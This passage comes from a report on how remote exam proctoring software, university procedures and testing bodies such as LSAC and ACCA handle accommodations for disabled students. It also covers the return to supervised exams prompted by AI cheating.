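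The accommodation letter can also arrive too late. Proctorio's exam settings lock once students have started the exam, and the University of Pittsburgh warns instructors to finish them before anyone attempts it. Oregon State University explains that the lock keeps exam conditions the same for all students. This is sensible for the class as a whole, but an accommodation is meant to give one student different conditions. If a classmate starts at 8 a.m. and the letter arrives at 9, the instructor can no longer change the settings, even for a student who plans to start at noon.

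According to ExamSoft's troubleshooting page for its exam program, Examplify, an accommodation that staff add after a student has downloaded the exam has no effect until the student removes the exam and downloads it again. Staff could therefore see the accommodation entered correctly while the student's computer runs the exam without it.

### Entering the letter in Honorlock

Seton Hall University's *Honorlock and Canvas* describes a box where the instructor types accommodations as notes, such as "Jane Smith is allowed a 5-minute restroom break." Only Honorlock's proctors and support staff can see these notes, so a student can't check whether the instructor entered her accommodation correctly, or at all. Seton Hall advises instructors to tell students about their accommodations separately. A student may also have to open a live chat and say that she has an accommodation before Honorlock's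 staff look it up.

Instructors have to set extra time in Canvas, the system that holds the course, because the exam runs there and Honorlock can't control its timer. The student's two breaks therefore require both a note in Honorlock and 20 more minutes in Canvas. Without the note, a proctor may object when she stands up, and without the added minutes, the breaks use up 20 minutes of her exam time.

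Honorlock describes this less clearly. It lists "additional time" among the accommodations that administrators can enter, and it also promises to respect the instructor's settings in the course system. An instructor who read only the company's description could type "20 extra minutes" in the box and assume the student would get them.

The notes are for people to read, and none of these guides describes the flagging software using them. To change what the software does, the instructor has to use settings that apply to the whole class. For this student, those settings would work as follows.

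| Item in the letter | Setting or rule for the whole class | What can still happen | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks | A box that allows restroom breaks | Honorlock flags the session when a student takes one | UMass Dartmouth |
| Medication on the desk | The written exam instructions | A proctor enforces a "clear your desk" instruction to which nobody added an exception | Inferred from University of Wisconsin–Madison |
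| Screen magnifier | Browser Guard, which blocks programs outside Chrome | Honorlock flags the attempt to open the magnifier | Inferred from UMass Dartmouth |

The flag for breaks is the oddest of these, because the software flags a student for taking a break even when the instructor has ticked the box that permits it. Ohio State University warns more generally that Honorlock may flag behaviour that matches a student's approved accommodations.

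Penn State's *Extended Time and Proctored Exam Accommodations* suggests that instructors set up a practice quiz about two weeks before the exam, and that students with accommodations contact live chat during it, as they would in the real exam. If a student's accommodation note is missing, there is time to get it added. The practice quiz is much less likely to show how a reviewer will treat flags in the real exam, because nobody has much reason to review flags from a practice quiz.

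### Why staff use a bypass instead of an exemption

As of May 2026, Ohio State was telling instructors that Honorlock does not let them exempt one student from an exam's settings. UW-Madison's *Honorlock Accessibility and Usability Information (Student)*, an older page that is no longer updated, has the same rule and adds that it applies even when the settings contradict a student's accommodations. In that case, Ohio State requires another form of proctoring, which can mean taking the exam without Honorlock.

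Staff and instructors can still make exceptions that the software can't. Honorlock's support staff can let a student skip the ID check if there is a note about it. Wisconsin–Madison describes a less formal exception to the room scan for students who can't lift a laptop. The student presses record, leaves the computer where it is, and can still start the exam. The instructor has to tell the student in advance that this is all right, because the software doesn't show this, and then disregard the flag Honorlock adds for a poor scan.

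Seton Hall also offers a separate exam, with all the webcam features turned off, for students who can't use a camera. The instructor then has to enter any correction to a question, change of date or new time limit in both exams.

A bypass turns Honorlock off for one student's attempt. Ohio State University's *Honorlock Exam Flexibility for Specific Students* describes two ways to do this. Staff can use the access code that Honorlock creates for every quiz to let in a student who doesn't have the Honorlock extension. This method suits a student who will never use Honorlock in the course. For a single exam, the instructor can ask Honorlock's support staff for a bypass code, which works with the extension installed.

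Either code would let anyone in the course avoid monitoring, so Ohio State forbids staff to give it to a student, even aloud. The instructor, the disability office or a testing centre has to type it in. If the student is at home, the instructor joins her on a video call, takes remote control of her computer and enters the code. This has to happen at the start of the exam, so a student whose instructor is teaching another class then may have to wait.

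A bypass is the most complete remedy for false flags because the software records nothing to flag. But Ohio State allows it only when suitable proctoring replaces Honorlock, so the student may have to travel to a testing centre or find a time when someone can watch her by video. That would leave a student worse off if she takes exams from a hospital bed, as one of Kwapisz and colleagues' interviewees did.

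Using a human proctor instead of software doesn't solve the problem of breaks either. The University of Wisconsin–Madison knows of no automated or human way to monitor a student who needs the toilet during a remote exam, so the instructor has to accept a few unwatched minutes. A flag during that time shows only that the student took a break the instructor had already approved.

### What Proctorio and Respondus allow for one student

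Proctorio states in *Encouraging accommodations and empathy* that its settings let instructors meet accommodation requests "on a per-user basis". The university guides describe something narrower. In Utah Valley University's *Proctorio Flexible Exam Settings*, unticking the box by a student's name turns Proctorio off for that student and sends them to a live proctor with a password, but it doesn't make the software less likely to flag a magnifier or an empty chair.

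The box exists in Canvas's Classic Quizzes, but in New Quizzes the only method is a password that the student enters, according to University of Tennessee instructions last changed in June 2023. Proctorio may have improved the process since then. *Disable Proctorio for a Student with Accommodations* describes a separate page of overrides for Moodle, another course system. An instructor who changes universities, or whose university changes its quiz tool, may have to learn a new procedure for the same accommodation.

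Instructors who want to relax Proctorio's settings for one student without turning it off can make a copy of the exam. Kansas State University's *Faculty Instructions* recommend this for students who use software that reads the questions aloud, which works only with particular Proctorio settings. The instructor protects the copy with a password and gives it only to those students. Proctorio's claim about individual settings is therefore true if the instructor is willing to set up a second exam. The copy may also have an unplanned benefit, because one or two attempts are too few for Proctorio to compare students with one another.

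Two universities that use Brightspace give contradictory instructions for exempting a student from Respondus Monitor. McMaster University's *Navigating Online Proctoring for Accommodated Quizzes* says that the Respondus settings apply to the whole quiz and that instructors can't exempt individuals. It gives eight steps for making a copy of the quiz without Respondus. Minnesota State University, Mankato's *Granting Students Special Access in Quizzes to opt out of Respondus* tells instructors to tick a box, "Not required to take this quiz", for the student. McMaster's guide may predate this option, or the two systems may have different features turned on.

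Copying the quiz can also cause problems. McMaster's copied quiz no longer requires Monitor, but it still requires LockDown Browser until the instructor changes that setting. The instructor also has to restrict the copy to the right students, enter the extra time again and make the copy visible. If the instructor forgets the last step, the student has no exam to open. UW Oshkosh's *Canvas* guide describes a similar method and also suggests printing the quiz on paper, which avoids the software altogether.

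UNC Charlotte's *How to Disable Webcam Recording in Respondus Monitor for Select Students* shows Canvas instructors how to create a password that lets certain students take the exam without the webcam or screen recording. This uses a Respondus option meant for supervised computer rooms. Charlotte needs it for its disability test centre, which bans webcam recording to comply with FERPA, the US student privacy law.

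However, the centre's staff can't apply the setting themselves, because they have no access to Canvas and can't edit webcam settings or passwords, according to UNC Charlotte's *Bypass Respondus Monitor Webcam (DS Test Center)*. A student could therefore arrive on time and be unable to start because the instructor missed a setting. If the exam isn't set up correctly by the time of her booking, she may qualify for a makeup test.

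### Accommodations that follow the student

Examplify attaches accommodations to the student's account, so they apply to every exam the student takes without instructors having to remember them. ExamSoft's *Legacy Portal* guide describes rules for extra time, spell check and "non-secure" mode, which relaxes the program's lockdown. According to the *Enterprise Portal* guide, only department and institution administrators can manage these settings. A non-secure exam could let the student with low vision run her magnifier, but none of these rules changes what the software flags on camera.

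A university's exam software account may also lack the rule a student needs. *Student Accommodation for Exam Soft using Read & Write Application* (Western University of Health Sciences, updated June 2026) describes a student who needed a reading program during exams. The university's ExamSoft account had rules only for time-and-a-half and double time, so faculty first had to copy every exam into a separate course that contained only this student. Staff describe this as more work with a "higher chance of error". ExamSoft already had a rule for non-secure exams that staff could apply directly to the student, but someone had to know to ask for it before the company's representative added it to the account.

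Meazure Learning's customers divide the work of arranging accommodations differently. At Idaho State University, faculty extend the time in the quiz and enter other accommodations under "Allowances" in Meazure's settings. At Boise State University, according to its *Exam Accommodations And ProctorU*, the instructor sets the extra time, but the student has to file a form before ProctorU receives any other accommodations. A student there could easily assume that the disability office had told everyone. Her extra time would be in place, but she would learn that the proctor had no record of her breaks only when she asked for one. CCAC, a community college in Pennsylvania, also asks students to tell their instructor in advance, and notes that ProctorU supports several screen readers but no tools that run as browser extensions.

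Some products let staff adjust the monitoring of one student. In SmarterProctoring, according to *How to Set Up an Accommodation* by Nikki S., staff can approve extra breaks, a magnifier, a fidget toy or chat-only contact with the proctor without entering anything about the disability itself. Common medications, including glucose tablets and insulin pens, need no entry at all. The proctor looks at them and lets the student keep them, so the student with diabetes does not depend on anyone remembering to enter them.

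A student who books a SmarterProctoring session before staff add her accommodations has to cancel it, wait for staff to add them, and book again. Students may wear glucose monitors, but if the monitor connects to a phone, the phone has to be behind the student and out of reach, where she can't read it.

Proctortrack lets staff allow short breaks for an individual student. eCampusOntario's *Proctortrack Instructor Support Guide* says that a break marks the attempt as suspicious if staff have set breaks to "prohibited", which implies that an allowed break doesn't. That would avoid the flags that Honorlock raises for approved breaks. According to Illinois State University, Proctortrack's settings apply to one student on one test, so staff have to repeat them for each exam. YuJa lets staff give an individual student different proctoring rules or none.

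Individual settings don't help if the person who knows about the accommodation can't change them. According to Examity's *Accommodations FAQs*, only administrators can manage settings that follow a student from course to course, while instructors can manage only the accommodations in their own course. This prevents an instructor from removing one of these wider settings because they dislike it, but an instructor who finds a mistake in one has to find an administrator, possibly on the morning of the exam.

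### What the proctor and the reviewer can see

Honorlock tries to solve this with live proctors, who review the software's flags and check the student's accommodations before intervening. If a student is approved for headphones, for example, the proctor leaves them alone. This is an advantage over software that interrupts students by itself, but it works only if the instructor has typed in the accommodation note. A proctor can also misapply the information, which is one possible reason Courtney Bergan was refused breaks during the LSAT.

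Even when the proctor correctly leaves a student alone, the flag can still reach the instructor. Ohio State University asks instructors to watch the entire video and to reassure students that flags for approved behaviour won't count against them. Oregon State University, by contrast, tells its Proctorio users that they should need to watch only brief snippets for a few students. Snippets save hours of work, but they can leave out a student's explanation. If a student tells the camera that she is about to take an approved break, then spends a minute finishing a sentence before she leaves, the snippet may start too late to include what she said.

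Small failure rates add up over these hand-overs. Suppose each of four steps succeeds in 95 per cent of exams: the letter arrives on time, the instructor notices the conflicts, the instructor enters everything correctly, and the proctor reads the note. If the steps are independent, all four succeed in about 81 per cent of exams (0.95⁴), so nearly one exam in five would have a failure somewhere.

A student doesn't always lose her accommodation when a step fails, since a proctor with no note of it may still accept her explanation. A wrongful accusation also requires a further mistake by the reviewer. If the reviewer caught 95 per cent of the cases where an earlier step had failed, only about 1 per cent of exams would end in a wrongful accusation. These percentages are invented, but refused breaks and interrupted exams are probably much more common than accusations based on a flag. An appeals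 process that considers only accusations would therefore miss most of the failures.

### What accessibility conformance reports test

Universities that want to know whether proctoring software works for disabled students usually ask the company for an accessibility conformance report. In it, the company, often with an outside auditor, rates its product against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard for websites and apps. Typical criteria are whether someone can reach every button without a mouse and whether a screen reader can announce what each button does. The finished report is often called a VPAT, which is the name of the blank form.

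In March, Honorlock (2026) reported that the pages instructors use supported 38 of 50 accessibility criteria and partly supported the other 12. Some of the faults affect how instructors handle accommodations. On the page where instructors watch recordings, enlarging the text to 200 per cent on Windows hid the videos and most of the list of sessions. People who navigate by keyboard couldn't reach the checkbox that filters sessions by flags. The checkboxes for allowed applications lacked proper names for screen readers, so a blind instructor trying to permit a student's magnifier might not hear which program they were ticking. Honorlock reissued the report in August with the same ratings and expected to release fixes through the third quarter of 2026.

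The student pages did better. In its August report on them, Honorlock (2026) rated 47 criteria as supported and three as partly supported. Twelve of the 47, such as one on controls that respond to moving the device, don't apply to the product, so 35 of the 38 applicable criteria were rated as supported. A criterion can also get that rating despite a fault. Honorlock rated the criterion on images as supported even though the sound-level meter in the microphone check has no text description.

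The March audit had rated the student pages lower. It gave the lowest rating, "Does Not Support", to the way Honorlock announced status messages, and Honorlock's July revision shows that the order of keyboard navigation had the same rating. One of the faulty messages was the warning "We cannot see you clearly", which appears during the exam. Honorlock did not notify screen readers of it, so a blind student could have been unaware that anything was wrong.

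Honorlock has since fixed this. Its own staff checked the repairs with the VoiceOver screen reader on a Mac, but not with JAWS on Windows, which the auditor had used. The auditor did not retest. The repairs may well work on Windows too, and a test with JAWS would be an easy way to confirm that.

The fix lets a blind student hear the warning, but the evaluators for these reports did not test whether it is correct. They worked through a sample exam, which included installing the software, photographing an ID, scanning a room and answering a proctor. WCAG has no criterion for what software infers from a camera, so a product could meet every criterion and still warn a student who is in plain view.

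Respondus (2026) has a cleaner report, dated April, with no criterion rated below "Supports". The company considers Respondus Monitor "essentially the same" as LockDown Browser for accessibility because students see nearly the same screens. That is reasonable for buttons and menus, but the report leaves out the webcam and flags that Monitor adds, which react to a student's face and movements.

Even for screen readers, a favorable accessibility report may not settle whether the software works. St. Francis Xavier University's *Create a TCAL Version of Moodle Quiz without Respondus* warns instructors that Respondus limits the use of screen readers, and recommends not using Respondus at all. Respondus lists the screen readers that work with LockDown Browser and says students must start most assistive programs before opening the browser. A supported program may not work if a student opens it afterward,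 which could explain part of the disagreement between the university and Respondus. Respondus also excludes the course system and its content from its tests, so an exam full of unlabelled diagrams would be inaccessible without affecting the software's rating.

Conformance reports also go out of date. When Meazure Learning posted its *Accessibility Statement*, its current report was from August 2024. An outside company, Deque, produced the report, so it is more independent than a company's check of its own repairs, but the software may have changed since then.

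Companies then summarise their reports for customers in stronger terms. Honorlock states on its accessibility page that its product conforms to WCAG 2.1 at level AA. Conformance at that level means meeting every applicable criterion, but Honorlock's own reports list three criteria that its student pages only partly meet and 12 that its instructor pages only partly meet. In a checklist on the accessibility page, the company also answers "Yes" to whether Honorlock is "fully ADA compliant". The ADA governs how organisations treat people, so software can't comply with it on a university's behalf. The University of Missouri System's *Honorlock Accessibility* page reproduces the checklist, including that answer. An instructor who reads it there could reasonably conclude that the university has checked Honorlock's compliance and that there is nothing left to arrange.

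### Who is responsible when an accommodation fails

Proctorio's 2021 guide made exam administrators "solely responsible" for choosing the settings and judging possible violations. Respondus assigns responsibility for accessible exam content to the course system. Ohio State makes instructors responsible for deciding whether a flag is a violation. Charlotte's disability test centre relies on instructors to change the webcam setting, and Boise State relies on students to pass on every accommodation except extra time. If nobody tells the proctor about a student's break, each party can point to a document that makes someone else responsible. The review of the UK's 2020 bar exams found the same confusion about who was responsible.

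The companies are right that instructors have considerable power. An instructor using Honorlock could allow breaks for everyone, leave Browser Guard off and write in the instructions that medication may stay on the desk. These changes would take a few minutes and prevent most of the problems the student with diabetes could face. Ohio State advises instructors to turn on only the settings they need to protect the exam. An instructor who turns on every restriction without thinking about who is in the class is partly to blame for the problems that result.

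But this solution changes the rules for the whole class. In a course of 150, accommodating one student would mean letting 149 others leave the room during a closed-book exam. Many instructors would refuse, and their concern about cheating would be reasonable. They would then have to copy the exam, arrange a bypass or leave the student to be flagged, because Honorlock has no settings for individual students. Proctortrack and SmarterProctoring do, so the limit is Honorlock's design choice rather than a technical necessity.

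Instructors also can't stop Honorlock from flagging breaks they have allowed, see how the software decides that a face isn't clear, or reopen Proctorio's exam settings once a student has started the exam. The university usually chooses the product, and it decides whether disability staff can edit exam settings.

The companies' claim is most accurate after the exam, when the instructor or a colleague appointed by the university decides whether a flag matters. The instructor can then read the student's accommodation letter and dismiss any mistaken flags, though many instructors never review them. But the instructor can't give back a break that a proctor refused, or the time a student lost trying to get her magnifier to run.

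McMaster University's disability office shares more of the work with instructors. It acknowledges that complex accommodations or assistive technology sometimes fail online, and that a student may then be unable to take the test that way. When this happens, a coordinator or assistive technology consultant works with the instructor to find an alternative. The instructor still has to set each student's extra time, but someone who understands the student's assistive technology is involved before anyone has to interpret a flag.

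## Results of the changes that institutions and companies have made

Some universities and exam bodies have dropped automated proctoring, moved exams back into supervised rooms, or replaced exams with other kinds of assessment, rather than adjusting the software for each student. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how disabled students fared before and after any of these changes. The evidence is mainly the new rules and a few counts that institutions made for other purposes.

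### Universities that dropped the software

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign stopped offering Proctorio after the summer of 2021, citing accessibility concerns. In March 2021 the two senates of the University of British Columbia restricted software that records students and analyses the recordings automatically, except in courses whose accrediting bodies require remote proctoring. Neither university seems to have published how disabled students' marks, complaints or withdrawals changed afterwards.

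Dropping the software also helps carers and disabled students who have not registered their disability, since neither group usually gets a bypass. Students who are not recorded do not have to disclose a condition to avoid flags or spend the exam trying to keep still.

Whether disabled students are better off depends on what replaces the proctored exam. A student who is often ill can still take an unsupervised exam from bed, without a camera, but may not be able to take an exam in a lecture hall at all. ProctorU made a smaller change in 2021 by putting a live proctor in every session, but live proctors can also misjudge students.

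### Why exams are moving back under supervision

AI cheating is the strongest argument for supervising exams in 2026. Roberto Serrano, who teaches mathematical economics at Brown University, let students take a midterm at home for the first time this year, after a fatal shooting on campus. Svrluga (2026) reports in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* that the average score was 96, up from the 60s to 80s in earlier years, and that nearly half the class got 100. When Serrano and his assistants gave the exam to ChatGPT, it solved one problem by an odd, roundabout method that many students had also used.

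This was one class with no comparison group, and an easier paper could also have raised the average. But an easier paper wouldn't explain why so many students took the same detour, and Serrano's conclusion that cheating was widespread is hard to avoid.

An honest student who scored 85 would have done well in most earlier years but ranked far down this class. If the instructor grades on a curve, that student loses marks because others cheated. Honest disabled students lose marks too, perhaps more if they have stopped using permitted software for fear of being accused of cheating. Some students want more supervision for this reason, and The College Fix's *Stanford students demand in-class quizzes to combat AI cheating* (2026) reports on one such demand.

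In England, the regulator, the Office for Students, is also pushing for in-person exams. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) describes its guidance on "secure" assessment, which in many cases will mean testing without AI. Three months earlier, the think tank Policy Exchange argued that unsupervised online exams do not meet existing rules, according to MLex's *UK universities need stronger exam regulation to keep pace with AI* (2026). But Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, told Times Higher Education that going back to exam halls would be a bad response to AI (*Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’*, 2026).

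Companies have also tightened remote exams, and Respondus Monitor now supports a second camera. A side view could let a reviewer see that a student is looking down at permitted scrap paper. But the camera also films more of the student's body, room and medical equipment, and someone with limited mobility may struggle to put it in place. A diabetic student who uses their phone as the second camera may be unable to check their glucose on it. No published test appears to show whether a second camera reduces or increases flags on disabled students.

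### The LSAT since August 2026

Until this summer, about 40 per cent of LSAT candidates took the test remotely. Since August, the Law School Admission Council has required nearly everyone to take it at a test centre. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the change to cheating services that exploited the remote test in mainland China.

LSAC also gave reasons that concern candidates' experience. In LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026), operations director Jackie Kumaran explains that most of the people who couldn't finish because of problems were testing remotely. Remote candidates also had most of the score holds, which are delays in releasing results for security reasons. If remote candidates were 40 per cent of the total and had more than half the holds, they were more than one and a half times as likely as in-person candidates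 to have a score held. A hold doesn't prove cheating, so the figure doesn't show how many remote candidates cheated.

LSAC's *LSAT Remote Testing and Distance Exceptions* lists four groups who may still test remotely:

- people with certain disability accommodations
- military personnel stationed abroad and their families
- people more than 180 miles or three hours' drive from a centre with space
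- people whose centre closes unexpectedly

For disabled candidates, the remote-testing exception can also be a requirement. LSAC approves the accommodations and then decides where the candidate should test. It prefers that candidates with a human reader test at home, because two people speaking would disturb a test room. Test centres provide the JAWS screen reader, Dragon dictation and ZoomText magnification, and a candidate who needs a different program may have to test remotely. LSAC's *How to Request Accommodations on the LSAT* warns that people whose accommodations need a separate room may also have to test in a particular way.

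A blind candidate who uses a human reader may have to take the test at home on camera, even if she would prefer a centre. She can ask for a centre because of her disability, or because she lacks the equipment or a suitable room, but must do so before a deadline. American rules let testing bodies make what the ADA National Network calls "alternative accessible arrangements", so requiring her to test at home may be lawful.

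Everyone who still tests remotely gets a live proctor and tighter security, according to Krinsky in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*. The remote group has been much smaller since August, and disabled candidates probably now make up much of it, so the extra monitoring falls heavily on them. Live proctors could help if LSAC trained them to expect readers, magnifiers and unusual movement, but its announcements don't mention such training.

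LSAC has also increased the paperwork. Candidates now need formal approval for any assistive technology, though the approval carries over to later tests. Since August 2025, anyone who wants a paper test has had to submit a new request, even if LSAC had approved an earlier one.

Candidates who move from home to a centre avoid the webcam, and those with tics or nystagmus may benefit most. But *Exam Feedback*, a summary of candidates' comments by the test-preparation company Test Ninjas, describes a display fault at centres in August that led LSAC to grant retakes. LSAC does not appear to have published how many disabled candidates asked for remote testing, how many got it, or how either group performed.

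### The accountancy exams since March 2026

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body based in the UK, moved its scheduled exams into centres in March 2026, but it still offers remote exams in countries where it has no centre. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* gives security as the reason for the move. Chief executive Helen Brand said that cheating systems were becoming too sophisticated for the safeguards, according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*.

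Sources disagree on whether disabled candidates can still take ACCA exams at home. *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, lists medical needs among the exceptions. *ACCA and the End of Remote Exams* (2026), by VICTVS, a company that sells remote proctoring, describes a strict case-by-case review of people who apply for additional support. But ACCA's own answer to this question promises support "within our exam centres" and mentions no exception.

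ACCA's *Additional support* lists rest breaks, readers, scribes, separate supervision and an "alternative site arrangement" as examples of the support ACCA offers. A home exam isn't listed, but because these are only examples, ACCA could still grant one. It can refuse an adjustment that affects the security of the exam.

A housebound candidate could reasonably object to that refusal, because ACCA already accepts remote exams from people in countries without a centre and offers one diploma remotely everywhere. Allowing a few housebound candidates would barely increase the number of remote exams, which ACCA says it keeps low to help it check them properly. ACCA would still have to verify their medical evidence, since someone who wanted to cheat would now have a reason to seek a home exam.

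Candidates' reactions were mixed. In PQ magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers*, one candidate faces a 280-mile round trip for each exam, and others point out that Northern Ireland has one centre and Devon and Cornwall have none. A disabled student asks whether ACCA is making special provision, while other students think there was a lot of cheating in the remote exams. The comments show which candidates expected to be worse off, but ACCA has apparently not published how many disabled candidates stopped entering.

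Under ACCA's *Post exam options*, the remaining remote candidates also lose the choice to rebook or withdraw after an exam from September 2026, and are responsible for their device and connection. They can still report circumstances that affected their performance.

### People who can sit an exam only at home

Some people can't get to a test centre, however well it is equipped. They may be in hospital, at high risk from infection, or in too much pain to travel. P2, who took a quiz from a hospital bed, could not have taken it at a centre.

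LSAC found that 93 per cent of domestic candidates in November 2025 lived within an hour of a centre and 99.7 per cent within three hours. The 6.7 per cent who lived between one and three hours away get no exception for distance, though some could face a six-hour round trip. LSAC counted all candidates together, so its figures don't show how many disabled people would find the journey impossible.

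Krinsky describes the medical exception as covering accommodations that a centre cannot provide. That description doesn't clearly cover someone who can't leave home but needs only extra time, which any centre can provide. LSAC's guidance allows exceptions beyond those it lists, so such a candidate could still apply with documents, but approval would not be certain.

LSAC's exceptions don't cover caring responsibilities, so a parent who can't leave a disabled child has to find someone else to look after the child during the test and the journey. ACCA accepts maternity notes as evidence for additional support, which should help pregnant candidates, but its categories don't include caring either.

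These losses are easy to miss because people who give up on an exam leave no record of a failed accommodation. LSAT registrations for August 2026 were about 5 per cent higher than a year earlier, but registrations among disabled people and carers could still have fallen. LSAC could check by comparing how many people with accommodations registered before and after the change.

### How well accommodations work in supervised rooms

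Several of the students Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed liked supervised exams. P1 and P6 preferred exams in person, and P2 was more comfortable with a professor she knew than with an unseen stranger. P17 takes proctored exams on a testing centre's computer, so she doesn't have to install the software on her own.

Accommodations also fail in supervised rooms, as the State Bar of California found when it counted problems at its last two exams. The State Bar has no remote exam to compare them with.

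Boyce's student newspaper feature, *‘Exam adjustments are awarded on a one-size-fits-all basis.’ Discuss*, reports that 24 per cent of University of Cambridge students had adjusted exams in Easter term 2025. All 18 students whose answers Boyce describes on whether the arrangements made a difference said they did, and one called them "degree saving". Students also complained of unclear deadlines and standard packages. One with a rare condition said staff accepted the proof and assigned an arrangement without asking much about the condition. The 18 may not be typical, because the feature was not a survey.

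Separate rooms and supervisors can also run short. *Critics Slam UC Berkeley School of Law* (Tanos, 2026), a hostile article that uses the disability office's own figures, reports that requests for the office to supervise exams rose from 3,822 in 2021–22 to 14,103 in 2024–25. Some of that rise may reflect the return to campus after the pandemic. Staff under this pressure may apply rules more strictly. Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Katherine Macfarlane Provides Perspectives* reports that in 2026 Ohio State University ended an automatic 15-minute grace period for late arrival at accommodated exams. A wheelchair user whose transport runs late could now lose exam time.

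### Coursework, open-book exams and oral exams

Coursework and open-book exams remove much of the reason for watching students. P1 could not see the point of proctoring an open-note test when "I have everything available to me". A student writing coursework can rest, take medication, use a magnifier or look after a child without being flagged. But AI can now do much of the work, so students may instead come under suspicion for how they write.

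Rules against AI use can disadvantage disabled students. Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, argues that some dyslexic students and students with ADHD understand the material but struggle to turn it into a structured argument, and that AI can help them organise their own ideas. Microsoft Word now includes generative AI, so a blanket ban could cover a program that students use for legitimate support. Morgan also worries that students will give up such support to avoid a false accusation.

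Morgan's argument works well where a course assesses knowledge of physics or history. It is weaker where the course assesses the ability to structure an argument, because the software would then do part of the work being assessed. A university therefore has to decide what each assignment tests before it bans or allows a tool. Morgan's argument is legal and educational, and doesn't measure how often the new rules catch disabled students.

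Oral exams make AI cheating harder, and they may suit a student who speaks more easily than they write. They can be much worse for someone with a stammer, hearing loss or social anxiety. Since the *Abrahart* ruling, a British university can't assume that it is allowed to require oral exams. Giving 150 students a 15-minute oral also takes 37.5 hours of staff time, about four times ProctorU's estimate for reviewing the flags from a class that size. *The perfect storm*, a report on AI and assessment in the UK, warns that the replacement methods can be among the most resource-intensive available.

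Morgan prefers the University of Sydney's "two-lane" approach. It separates secure assessments, which students take under controlled conditions, from open ones, in which the university expects them to learn with AI. The university judges students' achievement across the whole programme, so it doesn't have to secure every assignment.

Fewer secure exams would mean fewer chances for an accommodation to fail. In the earlier invented example, about 19 per cent of exams had a failure somewhere between the disability office and the proctor. If failures are independent, a student with four such exams has a 56 per cent chance of at least one failure, compared with 19 per cent for a student with one. But the remaining exam would probably count for more, so a failure would do more harm. Morgan gives no results for disabled students at Sydney.

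### Proposals for redesigning the software

Kwapisz and colleagues propose changes for exams that still need remote proctoring, but they have not built or tested any of them.

One proposal is a clear signal that recording is under way, like the red light on a camera, in a form that blind students can also perceive. Another is a "privacy nutrition label", a short standard summary of what the software collects. The signal would meet P9's wish to hear that someone was there, and the label could have shown P14 whether anyone kept the recordings. But P11 and P16 coped partly by forgetting about the monitoring, and a constant signal would keep reminding them. Telling students everything before the exam and letting them choose whether to have a signal during it would probably suit more of them.

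The researchers also want students to be able to consent to proctoring. That consent means little unless a student who refuses has another way to take the exam.

Being able to reach a proctor would have helped P2 when she needed to leave her desk. Honorlock already has live chat, so other companies with live staff could offer it too. Contact with a proctor isn't enough by itself, since P17 explained her magnifier and the proctor still enforced the flag limit. Proctors also need to know the student's accommodations and have the authority to set a flag aside. In fully automated proctoring, students would need another way to explain a flag, such as a button that adds a note beside it in the recording.

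The last proposal is to build calming routines and meditation into the exam, so that the software would prompt a student like P14 to close their eyes. This seems to add little risk of cheating, because students can't read hidden notes with their eyes shut, though they could still listen to an earpiece. Kwapisz and colleagues cite research in which meditation reduced test anxiety, but they call for more research on whether it would do so in a proctored exam. Researchers could randomly assign students with accommodations to comparable exams with and without the routine, then compare their anxiety, marks and flags. Comparing flags is important because the software could still flag students for looking away when they close their eyes as prompted.
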